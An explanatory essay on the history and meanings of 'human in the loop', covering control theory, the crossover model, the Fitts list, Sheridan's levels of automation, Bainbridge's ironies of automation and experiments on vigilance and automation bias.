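# The human in the loop in research on social agents and human-computer interaction

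## What a loop is and where a person can stand in it

A "human in the loop" is a person whose input a machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting depends on. Engineers first used the phrase in the middle of the twentieth century for the human operators of weapons and aircraft. Researchers who build software agents, social robots and computer interfaces later adopted it, and lawmakers and AI companies now use it too. It can refer to someone steering a vehicle, labelling examples for a learning program, chatting with a robot or clicking "approve" on a screen. The phrase alone doesn't specify which of these jobs the person does, and people are good at some of them and poor at others.

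### Control loops and information loops

A control loop is a cycle that measures a system's output, compares it with a goal and uses the difference to correct the next action. The usual example is a thermostat. A thermostat set to 20 degrees measures the room's temperature, compares the reading with 20, and switches the heater on if the reading has fallen below, say, 19.5, or off if it has passed 20.5. The heater changes the temperature, and the thermostat measures again. A heater on a timer has no such loop, because it runs from six to eight in the morning whatever the room's temperature.

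A driver keeping a car in its lane corrects errors as a thermostat does. The driver sees that the car has drifted to the left, turns the wheel a little to the right, sees the effect and straightens up. The simplest mathematical description of the correction is *u = k × e*, where *e* is the car's distance from the centre of the lane and *k* is how strongly the driver reacts. A person in a control loop has to respond quickly as well as correctly. A late correction is based on a position that the car has already left, and if it is also strong, the car swings past the centre to the other side.

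*The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) describes driving as three nested loops that run at the same time. The innermost loop consists of steering, braking and accelerating, and runs in milliseconds to seconds. The middle loop consists of manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or crossing a junction, and takes seconds to minutes. The outermost loop is navigation, which takes minutes to hours. A decision to take the next exit leads to a lane change, which leads to a turn of the wheel. Automation can take over one of these loops and leave the rest to the driver, so whether a driver is "in the loop" depends on which loop is meant.

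The phrase has another sense in ordinary speech, where someone who asks a colleague to "keep me in the loop" wants information. The American Heritage idiom entry for *in the loop* dates this use to the 1970s and explains the loop as a circle of people among whom information or responsibility circulates. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, separate this information loop from a control loop by what each leads people to expect. A person in an information loop does not normally have to do anything, while a person in a control loop is expected by default to make a decision that changes what happens next. The two senses are easy to swap. An insurer could truthfully say that a clerk is in the loop because the clerk receives a copy of every automated refusal, and most customers would take this to mean that the clerk decides.

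Wilson and colleagues go further and argue that the AI decision systems now in use contain no loop at all. In a robot, information flows in from the sensors and instructions flow back to the motors. A system that scores loan applications draws on data from many places, and the outcome does not routinely return to any of them. Wilson and colleagues make an exception for interactive machine learning, in which a person repeatedly sees what a model does and corrects it. Their objection is sound for a single refused loan but weaker over a longer period. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) describe overseers who read a system's logs every day or every week and then adjust its settings, which creates a slow return path. The objection also does not fit an AI coding agent, which runs a program, reads the error message and tries again.

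### In, on and out of the loop, and in command

The definitions that policy documents tend to repeat come from a group of experts whom the European Commission appointed. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) appeared in April of that year, after a first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The guidelines bind nobody. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published the same day, gives the definitions in a footnote:

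- *Human in the loop* means human intervention in every decision cycle of the system. The Commission adds that this is often "neither possible nor desirable".
- *Human on the loop* means that people can intervene during the system's design cycle, and that they monitor its operation.
- *Human in command* means that people can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it. They may decide not to use it, or keep the power to override what it decides.

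*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses "out of the loop", which is not among the three, for AI that runs by design without direct human input. Merat and colleagues use it for a driver's state. A driver is in the loop when controlling the car and monitoring the situation, on the loop when only monitoring, and out of the loop when not monitoring, so a driver who daydreams while steering is out of the loop. They treat these states as points on a continuum, since a car that steers itself but lets the driver feel the forces through the wheel keeps the driver partly involved.

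In the Commission's wording of the expert group's first definition, a person intervenes in every cycle. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022), a history of the phrase "human in the loop", summarises the same definition as a person *capable* of intervening in every cycle. Baum and Laux propose a test that distinguishes the two arrangements. If the system cannot produce a decision without the person, the person is a "gate" and stands in the loop. If the system produces decisions anyway and the person can stop or change them, the person is a "switch" and stands on the loop. For example, one computer might act once somebody approves, while another acts unless somebody objects within thirty seconds. Their screens might look nearly identical, but if the person steps away, the first system stops and the second carries on.

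This is the most usable test because it depends only on what happens when the person does nothing. By this test, a human in the loop is someone whose input the cycle depends on, and a human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can step in. A human out of the loop no longer acts in the process, or no longer follows it well enough to take over. The last condition accounts for what Merat and colleagues noticed. It also means that the daydreaming driver is in the loop by position but out of it by state of mind, which is awkward but accurate.

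One person can hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. The driver has no influence over emergency braking in the moment, though the maker may let the driver set its sensitivity beforehand.

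Current practice is looser than these definitions but still related to them. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) reserves "in the loop" for a person who approves every consequential action before it runs. Of the coding-agent loops it examines, 36 percent include human approval, mostly before actions that are destructive, involve money, or reach live or outside systems. The glossary of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* requires only that a human make or strongly influence the final decision. It notes that the term is also used more widely, for chat services that pass harder queries to a human, and suggests "human computation" as a better name for that.

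### Anderson and Fort's ten meanings

Marc Anderson and Karën Fort began studying the history of the phrase "human in the loop" through applied work on AI ethics, where they thought developers and industrial partners were using it fairly indiscriminately. They searched by hand for the phrase and for others such as "in the loop" and "the loop", mainly in the Internet Archive, because it holds old reports that journal databases leave out, and then in Google Scholar.

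The earliest printed use of "human in the loop" that Anderson and Fort found is in a 1958 progress report from the US Naval Research Laboratory. They think engineers were probably saying it by the mid-1940s. "Man out of the loop" appears in 1963, when Joseph Shea, manager of the Apollo programme, listed it among catchphrases already in use and remarked that the matter often came down to semantics. The aircraft-control patent that Merat and colleagues cite as one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" came nine years later. A hand search can only show that a phrase was in use by a certain date, so earlier examples may exist.

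They then sorted the uses by what the human was doing. For "in the loop" alone they list ten meanings:

| What the human is or does | Years of the examples |
|---|---|
| A part of a control system, to simplify and if possible replace | 1954, 1959, 1976 |
| A monitor of a control system | 1954, 1963 |
| A complex part of a calculating system, to replace if possible | 1979 |
| A hidden part of a seemingly automatic system | 1985 |
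| A live participant in a simulation | 1988 |
| A trainee within a simulation | 1993, 1995 |
| Someone involved with a computer system in any way at all | 1993, 1995 |
| A trainer of a learning algorithm | 1993 |
| A robot operator whom motion-control software assists | 1998 |
| Someone able to intervene in every decision cycle | 2019 |

The table begins four years before the phrase first appeared in print because Anderson and Fort also count implicit uses, above all in a 1954 paper by the Navy researchers Birmingham and Taylor. They list four further meanings for "on the loop", eight for "out of the loop" and one for "in command". Another reader might merge the parts to replace in 1954 and in 1979, which differ mainly in how complicated they are, but contradictions would remain. "On the loop" meant watching the progress of an automated drone planner in a 2011 paper and actively guiding one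 in a 2012 paper. "Out of the loop" covers both people whom designers have removed entirely and people who can still take back control. Anderson and Fort found almost no one objecting to these contradictions. Authors with a new situation to describe coined another term, such as "human over the loop" or "human under the loop".

Anderson and Fort see two opposed ideas of the person beneath this variety. One treats the human as a component that engineers value for its contribution and drop once a machine can do the same work. The other treats the human as an overseer who stands outside the system and is responsible for it. They consider the two logically inconsistent, since engineers keep removing people from automated systems while ethicists try to build safeguards that rely on the people who remain. They would give up the vocabulary and rate people by how much they take part in making the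 technology. A safety driver who can press a red button in a self-driving car ranks near the bottom of their scale, although the expert group's definition would place the same driver "in command".

Baum and Laux treat component and overseer as separate roles that one person may hold at the same time. The roles are in tension, which predictably causes trouble, but they need not be contradictory. Someone who has to approve each output before work can proceed is a component, and often has a quota or a queue. If an employer also expects that person to catch the machine's mistakes, the approval work makes this harder. A person who clicks "approve" on everything still meets the definition of a human in the loop but provides no oversight.

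### Agents and human-computer interaction

Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that people can use. It draws on psychology and design as much as on computer science. In this field, an agent is software or a robot that senses its surroundings and acts on someone's behalf or towards its own goals. Examples include a program that sorts a user's mail, a robot that guides museum visitors and a chatbot that keeps someone company. Most software, such as a word processor, does nothing until its user gives it input, but an agent acts between commands, so its designers have to decide when it should ask, what it should show and how its user can stop it. Research on social agents adds a role missing from Anderson and Fort's table, the human as the agent's social partner. The computer scientist Kerstin Dautenhahn used "human in the loop" in this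 sense in the late 1990s. Some recent writing uses the phrase even more broadly. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to requirements, design, development, deployment, use, operations and governance, which makes it hard to say who is outside the loop.

### Four questions for any role

A person's position in a system is weak evidence of whether they can do the job. It helps to ask whether they are there in time, are paying attention, know enough to judge, and can change the outcome.

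Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, arrive at a similar list from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science. Their overseer needs power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. They treat time as something that weakens power and knowledge, but it deserves a separate question because control loops are so sensitive to delay. Intentions matter too, since a racist overseer of university admissions could use the power to override for harm, but that risk depends chiefly on whom an institution appoints.

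Whether a person is *in time* depends on the decision. Someone who audits a week of automated benefit refusals may improve the next week's decisions but is too late to prevent the refusals under review. An approval gate solves this problem by making the machine wait for a person, which slows decisions down.

*Attention* can fail simply because a job is uneventful. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of autonomous vehicles, during which a normal person's mind will wander. Merat and colleagues report a similar effect in drivers, who look less at the centre of the road and more at other things as the level of automation rises. Where people look is only a rough measure of what they are thinking about, but a driver who is not looking at the road is unlikely to be monitoring it.

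The person needs *knowledge* of roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge need not be perfect, but it helps if some of it comes from a source other than the system. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger comes from long use of a warning system. The clinician can still overrule the system, but the judgement they use to do so was partly formed by it.

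A person may lack the power to *change the outcome* even when there is a button to press, because the button may be broken or the organisation may ignore whoever presses it. The European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says people often wrongly assume that operators have the authority to decide and a suitable means of overriding the system. How much power is enough depends on the system. A factory robot needs a stop button, but for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions officer can disregard the ranking. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) regard the lack of such power as the most serious failure, because the overseer is then responsible for preventing harm without any means of doing so, while everyone else believes that a human is in control.

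## The 1940s to 1960s: the operator as part of a control system

Engineers started writing equations to describe people during the Second World War, because they were building weapons that a person had to steer. A tank gunner watched the target through a sight and moved a hand control, and a motor turned the gun. The engineers already had equations for the motor and the turret, but none for the gunner, whose reactions also affected whether the gun settled on the target or swung back and forth across it.

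Aircraft designers had run into the same difficulty earlier. As McRuer and Krendel (1974) recount in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, a review for NATO, two British researchers concluded in 1930 that pilots were too adaptable to describe mathematically. A pilot would follow certain rules in one aircraft and change them, perhaps without noticing, in the next. McRuer and Krendel think the bigger obstacle was the lack of a theory of feedback. Engineers had a usable one by the early 1940s.

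### Gunners and the simple amplifier

Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer working in England, applied that theory to gunners. He measured how they moved the control of a power-driven gun as the error changed. He hoped the relationship would be roughly linear, with twice the error producing twice the response, because the existing mathematics of automatic control would then apply to the gunner too. Tustin divided the gunner's behaviour into a part that a linear equation predicts and a "remnant" that it doesn't, and later researchers kept the division.

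Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, wrote a report on tank gunnery in 1944. In two papers on the human operator, published in 1947 and 1948 after his death, he treated a person tracking a target as a chain of engineering parts. The senses register the misalignment, the nervous system computes a response, the muscles amplify it and the limbs transmit it. Craik also thought that people correct their aim in separate steps, about two a second, and finish each step once they have begun it. If the target swerves just after a gunner has started a correction, the gunner completes that correction before responding to the swerve.

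Craik's steps don't fit easily with a smooth linear equation, and researchers were still debating the problem more than twenty years later. *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller* (Gaines, 1969) compares the data supporting continuous models with the evidence that people act discontinuously.

*A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems* (Birmingham and Taylor, 1954) turned this kind of research into advice for designers. The two Navy researchers started from evidence that people respond more precisely and consistently when their task is simpler, at least for short periods. They concluded that the machine should do the difficult mathematics and leave the operator to act as a simple amplifier, which turns a small signal into a proportionally larger one. Suppose a gunner is following an aeroplane that crosses the sky at a steady rate. If the gun keeps turning at the rate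 the gunner last set, the gunner only has to nudge it when it falls behind. Birmingham and Taylor called this kind of relief "unburdening".

They saw human adaptability as both a benefit and a problem. In a passage that Anderson and Fort quote, they call it "a great boon to the control designer", since an operator will get the most out of even a bad control system. But it also makes people harder to model, because an equation that fits a person at one set of controls is invalid at another. They concluded that machines should replace people wherever feasible. Where safety required somebody to monitor the system, and that person could do a component's work more efficiently than the component, they would give the person that work too, making the monitor part of the machine.

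### The crossover model

Duane McRuer and his colleagues answered the complaint about adaptability by showing that people adapt predictably. In a demonstration that McRuer and Krendel describe, a professional instructor pilot held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger and watched a screen that showed only the error, the gap between a randomly wandering target and the machine's output. The pilot had to keep the error at zero. The experimenters then changed what the stick controlled.

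| What the stick set | What the person responded to | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's position | The accumulated error | 0.18 s |
| Its speed | The error itself | 0.14 s |
| Its speed, after a short lag | The error and how fast it was changing | 0.16 s |
| Its acceleration | How fast the error was changing | 0.43 s |

The figures in the first row come from a different, less practised person. McRuer and Krendel estimated all the delays by sliding one recorded trace over another until they matched.

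Counting integrals, or running totals, explains the pattern. Position is the integral of speed, and speed is the integral of acceleration. When the stick set the speed, the machine integrated the pilot's input once, so the pilot could act as a simple amplifier. When the stick set the position, the machine did not integrate, so the pilot had to. When the stick set the acceleration, the machine integrated twice, and the pilot cancelled one integration by reacting to the rate of change. In each case, the pilot and machine together acted as an amplifier, one integrator and a delay.

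McRuer's crossover model is this regularity written as an equation:

*Y*ₚ*Y*_c ≈ (*ω*_c / *jω*) *e*^(−*jωτ*)

*Y*ₚ stands for the person, *Y*_c for the machine, *τ* for the delay in seconds, and *ω* for how fast the error oscillates, in radians per second (a full cycle is about 6.28 radians). In engineers' notation, dividing by *jω*, where *j* is the square root of −1, means taking a running total, and the term with *e* means a delay. The crossover frequency *ω*_c is higher when the person reacts more strongly. The loop corrects most of an error that oscillates much more slowly than *ω*_c, and almost none of one that oscillates much faster.

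The equation also gives the point at which corrections start to do harm. A correction that lags half a cycle, or 180 degrees, behind the error pushes in the wrong direction. The running total always uses up 90 of those degrees, and the delay uses up more. The part left over at the crossover frequency is the phase margin:

phase margin = 90° − *ω*_c*τ* × 57.3°

The factor 57.3 converts radians to degrees. Take an operator with a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second:

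- With a delay of 0.2 seconds, *ω*_c*τ* is 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees. The phase margin is about 44 degrees, and the system settles on the target.
- With a delay of 0.4 seconds, *ω*_c*τ* is 1.6 radians, or about 92 degrees. The phase margin is about −2 degrees, and each swing is larger than the one before.

A late, strong correction can send a car across its lane. The limit for this operator is a delay of about 0.39 seconds.

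The slower operator could recover by reacting half as strongly. This lowers the crossover frequency to 2 radians per second and brings the margin back to 44 degrees, but the operator then follows the target less closely. By McRuer and Krendel's "1/3 law", a rule of thumb, the mean squared error is about a third of (*ω*ᵢ/*ω*_c)² times the target's mean squared movement, where *ω*ᵢ is the frequency of the fastest oscillation in that movement and *ω*_c is the crossover frequency. For a target that oscillates at up to 1 radian per second, the typical error rises from about 14 to about 29 percent of the target's typical movement.

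Real operators are in this range. McRuer and Krendel report a crossover frequency of 4.75 and a delay of 0.18 seconds when the stick sets speed, and 3.25 and 0.33 seconds when it sets acceleration. The formula above gives margins of about 41 and 29 degrees. These measurements support Birmingham and Taylor's advice, since operators were quicker and steadier on the task that let them act as simple amplifiers.

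MathWorks, an engineering software company, still supplies the model as a ready-made component, but warns that it holds only around the crossover frequency and not for a sudden jump in the input. Researchers also built a test of the operator's condition from it. In this "critical task", a person balances a machine that drifts away from its target by itself, and the experimenter increases the drift until the person loses control. The drift at that moment is a measure of the person's delay. Laboratories used such tests to study the effects of heat, noise, alcohol, amphetamine and enforced bed rest.

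Fatigue can enter the model as a longer delay or a weaker reaction, but the model has no place for the operator's goals or judgement. The experimenter sets the goal, which is zero error, and no term in the equation stands for choosing a target or deciding not to fire. Boredom was also largely absent from the data, because the operators were well-trained, highly motivated men who gave one task their full attention. McRuer and Krendel accept that the numbers describe people at their best. The crossover model therefore predicts well whether a person can act in time, but it assumes that the person is paying attention.

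McRuer and Krendel call the pilot an active and knowledgeable component. They note that adapting to an awkward machine strains the pilot, takes concentration and leaves the pilot less ready for the unexpected. A pilot might hold a hard-to-control aircraft steady but have little capacity left when an engine fails.

### The Fitts list

Keeping an error at zero is only one of the jobs that a designer might give to a person. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control, in which he and nine co-authors looked for a general way to divide work between people and machines. Their answer, which engineers know as the Fitts list, has eleven entries. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce the original:

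| People appeared better at | Machines of 1951 appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
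| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his co-authors were more careful than many of the engineers who later used the list. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines people would build, and that cost, training and maintenance also mattered. They also doubted that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when one broke down. They wanted people to have active work, because a controller who hasn't been following the traffic can't make sensible decisions in an emergency. They added that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand.

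Some objections to the list are that it is out of date. By 2011, as de Winter and Dodou acknowledge, machine learning had given computers a form of inductive reasoning, and computers could beat people at chess and, in some conditions, at recognising faces. But a designer could address these objections by updating the columns.

Other critics object to comparing people with machines at all. In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in the list, but argued that the comparison leads designers to remove people, because anyone who can be compared to a machine can be replaced by one. Fitts had come close to this view a year earlier. He wrote that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they could presumably build a device to do it at least as well, so people are better only at functions that psychologists haven't yet explained. He called his own attempt at a list "trivial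 and somewhat misleading".

Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a different objection in 2002. They argued that people and computers do not have fixed strengths and weaknesses, so a designer can't move a task from one to the other and expect everything else to stay the same. Giving a task to a machine creates new human strengths and weaknesses, which are often unplanned. One example, from the 1951 report, is the pilot whose manual skill fades.

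De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of what designers do. It predicts that designers will automate a function when a machine performs it better, and for the most part they have. Rival theories that stress teamwork between people and machines don't make clear what to automate. This defence is reasonable for the list as a description, but it doesn't address Dekker and Woods's point. A designer who automates everything that machines do better leaves the person with the remaining tasks, which often include watching the machine, and Fitts's group doubted people could do that.

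### Licklider's partner in thinking

By the 1950s some of the machines in these loops were digital computers. *There Is No Interface (Without a User)* (Scherffig, 2018) traces one way this happened. In the 1940s engineers at MIT set out to build a flight simulator, became absorbed in the digital computer meant to run it, and scrapped the cockpit. The computer, Whirlwind, kept the simulator's ability to respond to a person immediately. An operator could point a "light gun" at a mark on the screen and press a button, and Whirlwind would interrupt its work to register the choice. Whirlwind became the basis of the American air defence system SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment).

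In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider saw semi-automatic systems as a poor model for the future. He described the large computer-centred control systems of the day as projects that had aimed at full automation and fallen short. Their operators mainly did the jobs that had proved infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He wanted a partnership in which the computer helped a person to think.

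His evidence that people needed such help was a log of his own working time. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he counted as work. Keeping records soon became his main activity, so he cut the project back. The log still showed that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. For example, he once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. Each experimenter had measured the ratio of speech to noise differently. He spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He also noticed that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they involved.

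Licklider's log is weak evidence because it covers only his own work, and he hoped he was not typical. But the log includes a specific kind of work, done between decisions, that a computer could take over while the person still makes the decisions.

Licklider imagined a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable situations, which he considered already one of an operator's most important functions. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test it against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. This division resembles the Fitts list, and Licklider also contrasted flexible people with fast, accurate machines. But he expected their contributions to blend until they were hard to tell apart. He also wanted people to be able to give a computer a goal, as they would a colleague,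 instead of a list of steps.

Delay was an obstacle here too, though it was much longer than a gunner's. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with a computer of the time. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, then prints 20 feet of numbers that only suggest a tactic to try in simulation, by which time the battle is over. Computers fast enough to work with a person in real time were too expensive to sit idle while that person thought, so Licklider looked to time-sharing, in which many users divide a computer's time among them. He also wanted a surface on which person and machine could both draw.

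Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He conceded that machines would probably eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. By that estimate, there were perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

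## The 1970s to 1990s: the operator as supervisor

By the 1970s computers were becoming small and cheap enough to go inside the machines that people operated. A computer could then run a control loop by itself for a while, with a person setting its goals and watching the results. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, called this human supervisory control. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) quotes his definition, in which operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that itself closes the loop. Unlike a wartime gunner, who had to keep moving a control, a supervisor gives an instruction now and then and spends much of the remaining time watching.

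### Handing the loop to a computer

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed ways of controlling undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth. Many undersea jobs were different each time, so a fixed program couldn't do them, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do them alone.

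Distance also made direct control difficult. Suppose a vehicle is 3 kilometres away and communicates by sound, which travels through seawater at about 1.5 kilometres a second. An instruction takes 2 seconds to arrive, and feedback takes another 2 seconds to return. With 0.2 seconds for the operator's own reaction, the total delay is 4.2 seconds. By the crossover model, the phase margin falls to zero at a crossover frequency of 1.57/4.2, or about 0.37 radians per second. An operator used to working at 4 radians per second would have to make corrections less than a tenth as strong to keep the arm from swinging. A computer on the vehicle doesn't have this delay, so it can run the fast loop while the operator sends occasional instructions.

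T. L. Brooks, a student at MIT, built a system of this kind called SUPERMAN. To have it take a nut off a bolt, the operator first moved the arm onto the nut and pressed a button to record the position. The operator then pressed other buttons to make the arm grip, turn 180 degrees and pull. If the arm measured a strong force as it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm moved back, let go and repeated the turn. If the force stayed low, the nut was free, and the arm carried it to a box. After saving these steps, the operator could run them all by pressing one button.

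The operator could take over from the computer at any moment by pulling on the hand controller. But by then the controller and the arm were often in different positions, and the operator couldn't continue until the positions matched.

### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and Verplank's report is best known for a list of ten levels of automation. In slightly simplified wording, they are:

| Level | Who does what |
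|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests an option, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
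| 7 | The computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person |

The operator moves from in the loop to on the loop between levels 5 and 6, because the computer no longer needs approval to act and the operator can only veto its choice. If the computer on an undersea vehicle selects a cable to cut while the operator is looking at another screen, at level 5 it waits for approval, but at level 6 it cuts the cable because the operator hasn't vetoed the choice. At level 7 the operator can't veto the cut, because the computer reports it only afterward.

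According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the list was meant to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. It was never intended as guidance for designers, but engineers used it widely. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". A scale of levels even appears in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard.

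In 2000 Sheridan also revised the scheme with two psychologists, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. They split a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation. In air traffic control, the stages might look like this:

1. *Acquiring information*: radar finds the aircraft.
2. *Analysing it*: software predicts that two of them will come too close.
3. *Selecting an action*: software recommends that one of them climb.
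4. *Carrying it out*: software sends the instruction to the pilot.

A system could be highly automated in the first two stages and leave the last two to the controller. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens favoured something like this for risky work. They accepted high levels of automation for gathering and analysing information, but wanted lower levels for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

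### Bainbridge's ironies

A supervisor has to notice when the computer goes wrong and then take over. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes people worse at both. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Her argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. But the designer can also make mistakes, and these become a major source of trouble. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought much about supporting.

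These leftover tasks tend to be hard, and the operator no longer gets practice from the easy ones. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge thought that people who stop practising lose, above all, their sense of how strongly to act and when, which correspond roughly to *ω*_c and *τ* in the crossover model. After a long period of monitoring, a former expert may control the plant like a beginner. They then have to take over when something is wrong with the plant, and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

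Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

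Bainbridge thought it was humanly impossible to watch effectively for rare faults. An alarm can detect them instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Her most serious objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to confirm that those decisions are right. The person can't repeat the computer's work in the time available, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgement was too poor for the original task, it is unclear why it should be good enough for this one. The objection is strong when correct and wrong results look alike, but weaker when results are easy to check, as when an operator can see that a tank is overheating without following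 the computer's calculations.

Bainbridge also thought the job was bad because it was boring yet carried responsibility. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual control.

### Experiments on watching and trusting

Bainbridge's evidence that people can't watch for long came from Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who had studied the problem for the Royal Air Force. In his experiments, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours. The pointer moved one step a second but occasionally jumped two steps at once, and they had to report each double jump. They missed about 15 percent of these in the first half-hour and about 25 percent in the second, after which performance declined more slowly. A telephone message partway through restored performance for a time.

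This decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, is smaller than Bainbridge's summary suggests. She wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, but Mackworth's watchers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps after the first half hour. However, they had a signal to look for every few minutes, while a plant operator may wait months for a fault.

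Mackworth's watchers had nothing else to do, but most supervisors have other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how this affects monitoring. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

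After about 20 minutes, people caught roughly a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, and roughly four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whatever the reliability, so boredom can't be the whole explanation. People seem to have moved their attention to the manual tasks once the automation became predictable.

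It is less clear whether that is complacency. Complacency means checking a system less often than its error rate warrants, and a missed failure doesn't prove that someone checked too little. Neville Moray, another psychologist, pointed out that a person with several things to watch can divide their attention optimally and still be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To show complacency, an experimenter has to know how often a person should have looked and measure how often they did.

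A third problem arises when people notice the failure but don't understand the situation well enough to respond. Mica Endsley, an engineer, studied this as a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris asked people to make navigation decisions for a car. An expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a recommendation, provided one of several levels of support, from no help to full automation. Then the system failed, and people had to decide for themselves.

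After the failure, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked without it. They also understood the situation less well, although they still knew the basic facts. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Since the facts were available to people at every level, Endsley and Kiris concluded that those with full automation had processed them more passively. As Wilson and colleagues observe, "out of the loop" here refers mainly to an information loop, so a person who is out of it may have a working override but not know when to use it.

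The fourth experiment, described in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared people in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended what to do. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the ordinary instruments were always right.

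When the computer failed to announce an event that the instruments showed, people using it missed the event about 41 percent of the time. People without the computer missed about 3 percent of the same events. These misses are called omission errors. When the computer recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, people made commission errors by following the bad advice about 65 percent of the time. Both kinds of error are part of automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of looking for evidence themselves. Later researchers looked for this bias in people who review algorithmic decisions.

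These figures cover the occasions when the aid was wrong, so they can't show whether people are better off with it. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report from the same line of research, confirmed that the aid caused the omission errors but also found that it modestly improved performance on all the other events. Suppose the aid raises the success rate by *g* on ordinary events and lowers it by *L* on events it misses. If all events matter equally, the aid does more harm than good once it misses more than this share of them:

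*g* / (*g* + *L*)

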